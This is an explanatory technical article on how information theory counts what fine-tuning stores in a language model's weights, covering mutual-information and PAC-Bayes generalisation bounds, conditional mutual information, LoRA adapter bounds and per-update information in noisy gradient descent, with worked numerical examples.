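# What fine-tuning stores in a language model's weights: information measures and their use as a sign of overfitting

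## Fine-tuning, overfitting and how stored information is counted

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to adapt it to a narrower purpose, such as answering medical questions or solving mathematics problems. This changes the weights in response to new data, so the changed weights carry some information about that data. Information theory offers several ways to count that information in bits. Some researchers treat a high count as a warning of overfitting, which means fitting features of the training data that do not hold for new data from the same source. Others disagree, and much of the disagreement is about which bits to count.

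### Supervised and reward-based fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts that come with answers. Training raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity to maximise as

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is a prompt, y its answer and yₜ the answer's t-th token. The loss is the same quantity with a minus sign, usually averaged over tokens. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out which change in the weights would lower it, and takes a small step in that direction. One such step is an update. A complete fine-tuning, from the starting weights to the final ones, is a run, and a run may pass through the whole training set several times; each pass is an epoch.

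Reinforcement learning does without model answers. The model writes its own, and a checking program or a second model gives each one a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method of this kind called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the method samples a group of answers, here called attempts, and turns each reward rᵢ into a score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

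The update then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. Suppose that one attempt out of four is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four receive the same reward, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Because the score depends entirely on comparison within the group, practitioners often sample many more answers per prompt for GRPO than for older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64. The full objective also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update and penalizes drift away from an earlier copy of the model.

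Either kind of training can change every weight, or it can freeze the original weights and train a small addition, as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does. Hu and colleagues replace a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers and rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192. The trained A and B matrices form the LoRA adapter. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has about 3 million numbers, according to *LoRA Without Regret* by the AI company Thinking Machines. An adapter is convenient for counting stored information because everything the run has stored in the model is in A and B.

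### Overfitting, memorisation and task-specific overfitting

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on forty film reviews to separate praise from complaint, and every favourable review happens to mention the music. The model can learn to treat the word "music" as a sign of praise, which is overfitting. Its average loss might then be 0.1 on the forty reviews and 0.8 on new reviews from the same website. The difference, 0.7, is the generalisation gap. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) splits the expected loss on new data into the training loss plus this gap. A wider gap therefore does not always mean a worse model, because the loss on new data still improves if the training loss falls by more than the gap grows.

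A model memorises a training example when it stores details particular to that example. *FictionalQA* (2025) shows this clearly. It fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text, then gave them the opening of a document and checked whether they produced its last 50 tokens exactly. With repeated training, the models learned to complete the training documents word for word, while the rate of exact completion stayed near zero throughout for invented documents held back from training. Reproducing a text is weaker evidence of memorisation when the model could have worked the text out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. A model that outputs the digits may have stored them or may have calculated them.

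Task-specific overfitting occurs when fitting a narrow task makes a model worse at other tasks. *DeepSeekMath* reports an example on a much larger scale than ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 1.3 billion weights was trained on 400 billion tokens of computer code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The mathematics training raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 5.9% to 21.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the programming test HumanEval from 25.0% to 12.2%. Mixing the code and mathematics in a single stage avoided this loss and gave 29.3% on HumanEval. A generalisation gap measured only on mathematical text would not have shown the loss in programming accuracy.

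Real runs can show several of these effects at once. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared the model after 3 epochs with the model after 10. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 4.52 times as high on the GSM8K test solutions after 10 epochs as after 3, but accuracy on the same problems was 76.4%, against 75.6% after 3. A problem often has several valid solutions, and the later model gave a low probability to the one in the test set while still reaching the right answer by another route. The later model therefore looks overfitted if judged by loss but not if judged by GSM8K accuracy. Its average accuracy on six other mathematics tests was 58.1%, down from 60.2% after 3 epochs, with about half of the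 drop coming from one test.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a random variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that the shortest possible description of an outcome has an average length within one bit of the entropy. With natural logarithms in place of log₂, the same formula gives entropy in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Training losses are usually in nats.

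KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average extra length one pays for coding with a distribution Q when the outcomes really follow P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

The number of bits wasted by coding for the wrong distribution depends on which distribution is true and which one the code assumes. Coding a fair coin as though it landed heads 90% of the time wastes 0.737 bits per toss on average, while coding the 90% coin as though it were fair wastes 0.531. The difference can be much larger. If a die shows only even numbers, each equally often, coding it as a fair die wastes one bit per roll. Coding a fair die as the even-only one makes the waste infinite, because that code has no codeword for odd numbers.

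Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Let X be a fair toss and Y a witness's report of it that is wrong one time in ten. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit and after it 0.469 bits, so the report carries 0.531 bits about the toss. The measure is symmetric, and it is zero only when the variables are independent.

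Conditional mutual information is the information that two variables share once a third is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Conditioning on a third variable Z can lower or raise the mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y). For example, if a bag holds one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, someone might draw a coin Z at random and toss it twice, with results X and Y. The first result determines the second, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit, but anyone who knows which coin was drawn already knows both results, so I(X;Y|Z) is 0. If X and Z are instead separate fair tosses and Y records whether they match, Y alone gives no information about X, but Y and Z together determine it, so conditioning on Z raises the figure from 0 to 1 bit. Researchers who apply this measure to training choose different variables for Z, so their numbers shouldn't be compared without checking what Z is in each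 case.

### Why the weights count as a random variable

A finished model's weights are fixed, so they have no entropy. The definitions apply only if one imagines repeating the training run with different examples from the same source, a different shuffling order, or a different random seed for the starting entries of a LoRA adapter's A matrix. Xu and Raginsky therefore describe a learning algorithm as a noisy channel that takes in a data set S and outputs a set of weights W with probability P(W|S). The stored information is the mutual information I(W;S) between the weights and the data set.

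Two distributions do most of the work from here on. The posterior over weights, p(w|s), is the spread of final weights that training on a particular data set s can produce. Averaging it over all the data sets that might have come up gives the average posterior, p(w) = Σₛ p(s) p(w|s). If one writes out the two entropies in I(W;S) = H(W) − H(W|S), using this average for p(w), and subtracts, the result is

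I(W;S) = Σₛ p(s) Σ_w p(w|s) log₂ [p(w|s)/p(w)]

The inner sum is the KL divergence from the posterior to the average posterior, and the outer sum averages it over data sets. Stored information is thus how much the result of training on one data set typically differs from the result expected when the data set is unknown but comes from the same source.

For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight, either 0 or 1, and is trained on one of two equally likely data sets. The trained weight is 1 with probability 0.9 for the first data set and 0.1 for the second. The average posterior gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The KL divergence of each posterior from this average is 0.531 bits, so I(W;S) is 0.531 bits, the same as for the unreliable witness.

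In practice nobody can list every data set that might have occurred, so researchers replace the average posterior with a prior over weights that they fix before seeing the data. This can raise the average KL divergence but never lower it. With a prior that gives the value 1 a probability of 0.9, the toy model's average KL divergence becomes 1.268 bits, which is the mutual information of 0.531 plus 0.737 from the badly chosen prior. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) prove in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that, in general, the average posterior is the prior that minimizes the expected KL divergence, and that this minimum equals the mutual information. The KL divergence from one run with a convenient prior is therefore only one term in an average that is itself an upper bound on I(W;S).

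### Codelength and prediction

Information can also be counted from the text instead of the weights. The codelength of a text under a model is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it, which is the sum over tokens of −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their codelengths are 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes arithmetic coding, which uses such probabilities to compress the text into a file of about this length.

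Predicting text well is therefore equivalent to encoding it in few bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that ordinary training, by minimising the loss, also minimises the codelength of the training text. On average, the codelength cannot fall below the entropy of the source. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that with arithmetic coding the average codelength is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence between source and model plus 2 bits of overhead. The rise in perplexity that Ruan and colleagues observed equals roughly 2.2 extra bits per token of the test solutions.

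Suppose that after fine-tuning, the 6-bit text above takes 2 bits to encode. The model now predicts this text better, but part of the 4-bit saving may come from learning what such texts are generally like rather than from storing this one. Separating the two parts requires a reference model, which represents what can be known about the text without training on it.

### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter a model's output probabilities. Its simplest case is a model with one weight θ, the probability that a coin lands heads. The derivative of the log probability with respect to θ is 1/θ for heads and −1/(1−θ) for tails. Squaring these and averaging over the model's own tosses gives

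F(θ) = 1/[θ(1−θ)]

which is 4 at θ = 0.5 and 11.1 at θ = 0.9. The same small nudge to θ changes the predictions more, in the sense of KL divergence, when the coin is already lopsided. For a small change δ the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½Fδ² nats. (Achille and colleagues print the expansion without the ½.) Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.02 nats, and the exact figure is 0.0204.

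With many weights, F becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each weight, and the estimate becomes ½δᵀFδ, where δ lists the changes in the weights. Even for an adapter of 3 million numbers, the matrix has 9 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it. Despite its name, Fisher information is not a count of bits about the training data. Achille and colleagues note that it is calculated from the inputs and the model's own outputs, never the correct answers. Researchers can use it in a bit count only after choosing a prior and a posterior over the weights, such as two bell-shaped distributions.

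### The question that divides the three views

An adapter fine-tuned on a thousand worked algebra solutions may store the layout they all share, methods that would solve other problems from the same source, and the surname of a shopkeeper in problem 412. I(W;S), the mutual information between the weights and the training set, counts all of this together. Xu and Raginsky prove that a small I(W;S) guarantees a small expected generalisation gap, which supports keeping the total low. Morris and colleagues exclude information about the source in general and count only the rest, which they call unintended memorisation. Other researchers argue that a model can store a great deal, including details like the surname, and still do well on new problems, so even unintended memorisation may be harmless. This leaves open which part of the stored information, if any, signals overfitting.

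## The view that limiting stored information limits overfitting

A training program that returned the same weights whatever its data would never overfit. On average, its model would do equally well on the training examples and on new ones, so the expected generalisation gap would be zero. A gap appears only when the weights depend on which examples were in the training set. The mutual information I(W;S) between the weights W and the training set S measures that dependence, and the case for limiting it rests on a theorem that uses it to give an upper bound on the gap.

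### The mutual-information bound

Russo and Zou proved the first version of the theorem, for a finite set of possible models, and Xu and Raginsky extended it to sets of any size. If the training set consists of n independent examples from one source, then

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S) / n)

with I(W;S) in nats. The number σ describes how widely the loss varies from one example to another. Formally, for any fixed set of weights, the loss ℓ must satisfy ln E[exp(λ(ℓ − E[ℓ]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every number λ, where E stands for the average. This excludes losses whose extreme values are too common. Any loss that stays between a and b qualifies, with σ = (b − a)/2, so σ is ½ for an error rate. The ordinary training loss of a language model has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability as close to zero as one likes. One way round this is to clip the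 loss at some maximum, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, suggest.

The proof starts from the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula for KL divergence. For any two distributions P and Q, and any function F for which the averages exist,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − ln E_Q[exp(F)]

In words, if a function's average under P is much higher than we would expect from its values under Q, then P and Q must be far apart. The rest of the argument has four steps.

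1. Let P be the joint distribution of a training set and the weights that come out of training on it. Let Q pair those weights with a fresh data set from the same source, one that had no part in the training. KL(P‖Q) is then exactly I(W;S).
2. Let L(w) be the expected loss of weights w on new data and L_s(w) their average loss on data set s. Choose F = λ(L(w) − L_s(w)). Under P, the average of F is λ times the expected generalisation gap.
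3. Under Q, the weights have had no contact with the data set, so L_s(w) is an average of n independent losses that scatter around L(w). Averaging n of them shrinks σ to σ/√n, and ln E_Q[exp(F)] is therefore at most λ²σ²/(2n).
4. Together these give I(W;S) ≥ λ·gap − λ²σ²/(2n) for every λ. The right-hand side is largest when λ = n·gap/σ², where it equals n·gap²/(2σ²). Solving for the gap gives the bound.

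(Xu and Raginsky use L_s(w) in the second step without subtracting L(w). The third step can then fail if some weights have a higher expected loss than others, and the subtraction repairs it.)

The argument does not depend on the number of weights, the type of network or the training method. A model with billions of weights has the same guarantee as a model with ten if training stores equally little information in both. Xu and Raginsky also point out that processing the weights after training, such as by rounding them or adding noise, can never increase I(W;S). These are therefore simple ways to lower the ceiling on the gap, although they may also raise the training loss.

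### How much a run may store

For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to √(I(W;S)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples, keeping the bound to 0.1 requires I(W;S) to be at most 2 × 10,000 × 0.1² = 200 nats, or 289 bits. That is 0.029 bits per example, and the total is about the size of eighteen 16-bit numbers. The limit on I(W;S) grows in proportion to the number of examples and to the square of the accepted gap. For a gap of 0.05 it is 50 nats, and with only 500 examples a gap of 0.1 allows 10 nats. Once I(W;S) passes 2n nats, or 20,000 for 10,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the gap.

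These figures are about the average over many imagined runs. A single run could still have a large gap, and guarding against that is expensive. Xu and Raginsky prove that the gap exceeds α with probability at most p if

n ≥ (8σ²/α²) × [I(W;S)/p + ln(2/p)]

For 10,000 examples, α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the allowance drops from 200 nats to about 2.3.

The original version by Russo and Zou replaces I(W;S) with the mutual information between the weights and the list of training losses that every possible model would have had on the data. This quantity is never larger than I(W;S), because the list is calculated from the data and may omit much of it, so the bound is at least as tight. If two training sets gave every possible model the same losses, being able to infer from the weights which set was used would not matter for the gap. However, the list is hard to work with for a neural network, and later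 work has mostly used I(W;S).

The theorem guarantees a small expected generalization gap when a model stores little information, but it does not imply a large gap when the model stores a lot. Critics of this view have built counterexamples in which a model stores a lot of information and the gap is still small.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the pretrained model

Since the average KL divergence from the posterior to a prior chosen in advance is never below I(W;S), it can take the place of I(W;S) in the bound at the price of a higher ceiling. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") go further and use the KL divergence of a single run. Achille and colleagues build on one that McAllester proved. Take a loss between 0 and 1 and choose a constant c above ½ in advance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

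loss on new data ≤ [1 / (1 − 1/(2c))] × [training loss + (c/n)(KL(posterior‖prior) + ln(1/δ))]

Both losses are averages over weights drawn at random from the posterior. With 10,000 examples, a training loss of 0.1, a KL divergence of 200 nats, δ = 0.05 and c = 2, the loss on new data is at most 0.187. The PAC-Bayes bound thus allows 200 nats at 95% confidence, compared with 2.3 for the mutual-information bound. It allows more because it uses the KL divergence of the actual run, whereas I(W;S) is an average over runs that can be low even when rare runs overfit badly.

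Having to choose c in advance weakens the guarantee. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) avoids this with a bound whose constant the analyst can tune after training, without a penalty and without setting data aside.

Despite the name, the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule, and the bound holds even for a bad prior, though it may then be useless. For fine-tuning there is an obvious good one, which is a bell-shaped cloud of weights around the pretrained model. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, θ the fine-tuned weights and τ the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. If the posterior is a cloud of the same width around θ, then

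KL(posterior‖prior) = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2τ²)

The numerator is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) lets τ differ between layers and sums the result over the layers. *LENSLLM* (2025) uses the same construction for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to reward-based training and centres the prior on the pretrained model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model from its pretrained behaviour.

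Centring the prior on the pretrained weights makes a strong case for the view, because the bound then depends on what fine-tuning changed and not on everything the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a run trains 3 million weights and moves each of them by 0.001, so the sum of squares is 3. With τ = 0.1 the KL divergence is 150 nats, which is small enough for a useful bound with 10,000 examples. With τ = 0.01 it is 15,000 nats, which is too large. But the guarantee is for the noisy weights, and at τ = 0.1 the noise is a hundred times larger than the changes made by fine-tuning, which may ruin the model and raise the training loss in the formula. The bound is therefore most useful when the model still works after large noise is added to its weights.

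Setting τ to zero does not help either. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) notes that the KL divergence from a single exact set of weights to a continuous prior is generally infinite. It also uses the PAC-Bayes bound to explain why fine-tuning on a short price history adds little to a pretrained forecasting model. The bound allows a KL divergence proportional to the number of fine-tuning examples, so with a small data set the weights can change only a little.

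### When the fine-tuning data were already in pretraining

The prior must be independent of the examples used in the bound. As in the third step above, the proof relies on the fact that weights chosen independently of a data set do no better on it, on average, than on new data. If the pretraining corpus contained the fine-tuning examples, weights near θ₀ may already fit them unusually well.

In an extreme case, a pretrained model has memorised all 10,000 fine-tuning examples and makes no errors on them, but gets 30% of new examples wrong. Fine-tuning then has no errors to correct and hardly changes the weights. If one ignores the overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data and enters a training error of 0 and a KL divergence of 0, with c and δ as before, the formula appears to guarantee an error rate below 0.1% on new data. The KL divergence leaves out the information about the examples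 that the model stored during pretraining, because it measures only the change from θ₀.

Researchers can use data to choose a prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which applies PAC-Bayes bounds to the choice of prompts instead of weights, explains that these data must be separate from the data that the bound uses to measure the training loss, or their influence must be accounted for in some other way. For a fine-tuned language model, the simplest approach would be to calculate the bound from examples that were not in the pretraining corpus, but their absence is hard to check when the developer has not published the corpus.

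### Information in the weights

If the PAC-Bayes bound limits the loss on new data, one might as well train the model to make the bound small. For a fixed c, this means minimising

training loss + β·KL(posterior‖prior)

with β = c/n. This is the trade-off objective, and β sets the price of a nat. With 10,000 examples and c = 2, storing one more nat is worthwhile only if it lowers the average training loss by at least 0.0002. Achille and colleagues use the objective to define the information in the weights, which is the KL divergence of the posterior that minimises it. Their posterior does not have to describe what repeated runs would produce. It can be noise that the analyst adds to one finished set of weights, and the definition then measures how precisely one needs to know those weights in order to keep the training loss low. A weight that one can randomise without harm contains no information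 about the task. When the noise does describe repeated runs and the prior is the average posterior, the expected KL divergence is I(W;S) again.

Suppose that the posterior may take any shape. Xu and Raginsky show that the best choice is then the Gibbs distribution,

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−training loss(w)/β)

which starts from the prior and shifts probability towards weights that fit the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, its expected generalisation gap is at most 1/(2nβ). They also bound the loss itself, which matters because a small gap is no use if the model is bad. Let the weights come from a finite or countable set, as they do once a computer has rounded them, and let w° be the best weights in the set. The expected loss on new data is then at most

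L(w°) + β ln(1/prior(w°)) + 1/(2nβ)

If n is 10,000, β is 0.001 and the prior gives w° a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, the two extra terms are 0.05 each, so the model comes within 0.1 of the best possible loss. If the prior gives w° a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, no value of β brings their sum below 1. Limiting information therefore works well if good weights are easy to describe relative to where training starts, and a pretrained model is valuable because it provides such a starting point.

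Achille and colleagues consider the Gibbs distribution impractical for real deep networks, and they work with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Let the prior have standard deviation λ in every weight, and let H be the matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves upwards around the final weights. The best Gaussian noise is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and close to the width of the prior in directions where it is flat. For a single weight with curvature h, which training moved by δ from the centre of the prior, the information comes to

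½[ln(1 + a) − a/(1 + a) + δ²/λ²] nats, where a = λ²h/β

A weight that has not moved and has no effect on the loss costs nothing. If a is 100, one has to know the weight about ten times as precisely as the prior does, and this costs 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, plus the charge for moving. (Achille and colleagues centre the prior at zero, and their constants differ slightly because they omit the usual ½ from the expansion of the loss.)

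Over all the weights, the logarithms add up to ½ ln det(I + λ²H/β), where I is the identity matrix and det the determinant. When the model predicts nearly all training examples correctly, H is close to the Fisher information matrix F, so F can replace H, and the main term in the information is then the log-determinant of F, apart from constants. Achille and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on pictures from two to ten classes and found that the trace of F, a simpler summary of its size, rose with the number of classes. This fits the idea that a harder task puts more information into the weights, but the experiment did not test whether more information meant a wider generalisation gap.

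Gaussian noise makes the calculation possible but can greatly overstate the result. Achille and colleagues computed both the mutual information and the Gaussian information for a small problem, in which a model with one trained parameter estimates the mean of 100 numbers. The mutual information was about 4 nats, while the Gaussian information was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, even with the most favourable Gaussian prior. Training with smaller batches lowered both, so a method that reduces the Gaussian information, which can be measured, may also reduce the mutual information, which the theorem uses.

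Wang and colleagues take a different Gaussian shortcut, in which the prior is centred on the starting weights and has the spread that one would expect if training were repeated on resampled versions of the data. The spread is approximately the inverse of nF, and with equally wide prior and posterior the KL divergence becomes

(n/2) δᵀFδ

where δ now lists the changes in all the weights. If the changes are small, this is roughly the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning, summed over n examples. A shift of 0.02 nats per example, like the coin's move from 0.5 to 0.6, adds up to 200 nats over 10,000 examples, the entire allowance for a gap of 0.1. (Wang and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, because they only need the quantity up to a constant.) The shortcut provides an estimate and no guarantee, since the width of the prior comes from the training data.

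Researchers have also used such objectives to fine-tune language models. *PAC-tuning* (2023) minimises the training loss plus a PAC-Bayes term, and at the same time learns how much noise to use in later training. It argues that lowering the bound lowers the generalisation error whenever the bound is low enough to be informative.

### Which example of each pair was in the training set

When data are continuous, a program can have infinite mutual information with them without overfitting. One example is a program that outputs the exact average of some normally distributed real numbers. The average has infinitely many digits, all of which depend on the data, but the average of a large sample is still a good estimate for new data. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) avoids this problem by measuring information about which examples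 the program used, rather than about what the data were.

Their definition imagines n pairs of examples, all drawn independently from the same source. For each pair, a fair coin decides which example goes into the training set, and the other plays no part in training. Let Z̃ be the full pool of 2n examples and U the list of n coin results. The measure is the conditional mutual information

I(W;U|Z̃)

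which is how much someone who already has the whole pool would learn about the coin results from the weights. It cannot exceed n bits, because n fair coin tosses have an entropy of n bits and nobody can learn more about them than there is to know. If the weights give away k of the training examples and say nothing about the others, the measure is k bits, however long or detailed each example is.

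This also explains how the measure relates to stored information. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(W;S) = I(W;Z̃) + I(W;U|Z̃)

The first term on the right is the information the weights contain about the pool as a whole, which the paired measure excludes. In the algebra example, the layout that all the solutions share is visible in the pool, so finding it in the weights gives little information about the coins. Finding the shopkeeper's surname from problem 412 does give information about them, as long as the other example in the pair lacks that surname.

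For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √(2 I(W;U|Z̃) / n)

again in nats. The expected gap equals the average difference in loss between the unused and the used example of each pair. If the weights carried no information about the coins, swapping the two would make no difference and the gap would be zero. To measure the departure from this, the proof applies the variational formula to the real coins and a fresh set of coins. With fresh coins, the difference in each pair is equally likely to be positive or negative and never larger than 1, so that for any t above 0 the gap is at most I(W;U|Z̃)/t + t/(2n). The best choice of t gives the square root.

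With 10,000 pairs, a ceiling of 0.1 allows 50 nats, or 72 bits. That is a quarter of the amount allowed earlier, but the paired measure is never larger than I(W;S) and may be far smaller. If someone with access to the weights can pick out the training example in each pair with an average accuracy of 60%, then the weights carry at least 290 bits about the coins, and the ceiling cannot be lower than 0.20. This guessing is a form of membership inference, so the measure connects the theory to something researchers can test.

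When the training loss is exactly zero, a sharper bound applies: the expected loss on new data is at most I(W;U|Z̃)/n, with the information in bits. For example, if a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 training examples and its weights carry 1,000 bits about the coins, its expected error rate on new examples is at most 10%. If the weights carry the maximum of n bits, the bound is 100%, which is true of any model.

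Steinke and Zakynthinou themselves point out two limits of the paired measure. First, a low value cannot rule out occasional severe overfitting. An algorithm that outputs fixed weights in 99 runs out of 100 and overfits completely in the remaining one has a measure of only about n/100. Second, the measure does not add up across stages of training when each stage depends on the results of the previous one, as successive updates do. Plain mutual information does add up in this case, and penalties on individual updates build on that property.

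### A bound for LoRA adapters

The size of a LoRA adapter limits how much a run can store in it. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, assume that each number has q bits. The mutual information between the adapter and the data cannot exceed the entropy of the adapter, and the entropy cannot exceed q bits times the number of trained numbers. For rank r, and matrices with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the mutual-information bound becomes

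|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √[(2σ² q r ln 2 / n) × Σ(d_in + d_out)]

where the sum runs over the matrices that have an adapter. (The lemma as printed has the sum outside the square root, but the proof puts it inside.)

A rank-1 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, or about 90,900 nats. For 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the ceiling on the gap is 2.1, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1 would take 4.5 million examples. A rank-1 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million numbers and can hold 48 million bits. Its ceiling is 41 for 10,000 examples, and lowering that to 0.1 would take 1.7 billion examples.

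The result is so weak because it counts every bit the adapter can hold, whether or not training stored anything there. A run that stored 289 bits in the same adapter would easily satisfy the original theorem. A useful guarantee requires showing that the trained adapter can be described in far fewer bits than its file size suggests. Compression bounds for models trained with rewards take this approach.

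Zhu and colleagues use the bound mainly to compare methods. For a square weight matrix, freezing A at its random starting values and training only B halves the number of trained values, which lowers the bound by a factor of √2. In their experiments with image classifiers, training one of the two matrices generally gave a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than training both. Whether test accuracy also improved depended on the data. With rank 8, training only B raised it from 73.5% to 77.4% on images from the data set VLCS, but lowered it from 87.3% to 79.9% on TerraIncognita, where low-rank adapters had trouble fitting the data. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) adds that the result of Zhu and colleagues covers only the average gap over many draws of the data and of the random matrix A, whereas someone who fine-tunes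 a model usually has one of each.

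## Charging each update for the information it adds

The bound for LoRA adapters counts every bit an adapter could hold, however little training stores in it. A more precise method counts only the information each update could have added. Mutual information suits this method because its chain rule makes the sum of these amounts an upper bound on the total. Researchers have used the rule to prove bounds for noisy training, and one method for training reasoning models subtracts a penalty from the model's reward based on an estimate of the information added.

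### The chain rule over updates

Let W₀ be the starting weights, chosen without reference to the training set S, and let W₁, …, W_T be the weights after each of T updates. The final weights cannot reveal more about S than the whole sequence does, and the chain rule splits the sequence's information into one term per update:

I(W_T;S) ≤ Σₜ I(Wₜ;S | W₀, …, Wₜ₋₁)

In ordinary training, an update depends on the past only through the latest weights, apart from the data and fresh randomness. Forgetting the older weights can then only raise each term, which gives the simpler ceiling

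I(W_T;S) ≤ Σₜ I(Wₜ;S | Wₜ₋₁)

Each term is the mutual information between Wₜ and the training set, conditional on the previous weights, Wₜ₋₁. It measures how much someone who already has Wₜ₋₁ would learn about the training set from Wₜ. Many training programs also keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and W must then include that average.

The sum can be much larger than the information in the final weights. In the earlier toy model, a single weight matches one of two equally likely data sets with probability 0.9 and carries 0.531 bits about which one it was. Suppose ten updates each set the weight afresh in this way. The last weight still carries 0.531 bits, but the first update adds 0.531 bits to the sum and each later one adds 0.211, for a total of 2.43 bits. One bit is enough to identify the data set, so the sum counts the same information several times.

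An update can also erase information, and the sum gives no refund for that. The net change in stored information is

I(Wₜ;S) − I(Wₜ₋₁;S) = I(Wₜ;S | Wₜ₋₁) − I(Wₜ₋₁;S | Wₜ)

The first term on the right is the information in the new weights that was not in the old ones, and the second is the information in the old weights that is no longer in the new ones. In the toy model, each update after the first adds 0.211 bits and erases the same amount. The chain rule counts only the first term, which is never negative, whereas the net change can have either sign.

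### Bounds for noisy gradient descent

To get a number out of the chain rule, one needs a ceiling on each term. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, found one for training that adds noise to the weights at every update:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ F(Wₜ₋₁, Zₜ) + ξₜ

Here Zₜ is the example or batch that the update uses, ηₜ is the step size, and F is the direction of the step, usually a gradient that the training program clips to a length of at most L. The last term, ξₜ, is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₜ in each of the d weights. Training of this kind goes by the name of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Its information per update satisfies

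I(Wₜ;S | Wₜ₋₁) ≤ (d/2) ln[1 + ηₜ²L²/(dσₜ²)] ≤ ηₜ²L²/(2σₜ²)

in nats. Someone who knows Wₜ₋₁ and then sees Wₜ receives the gradient step blurred by noise, much like a message on a bad telephone line. The squared length of the step is at most ηₜ²L², and the noise contributes dσₜ² on average. Among all distributions with that total, an evenly spread Gaussian has the highest entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the noise alone gives the first ceiling, and the second follows because ln(1 + x) is at most x.

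Putting the sum into Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √[Σₜ (ηₜ²L²/σₜ²) / (4n)]

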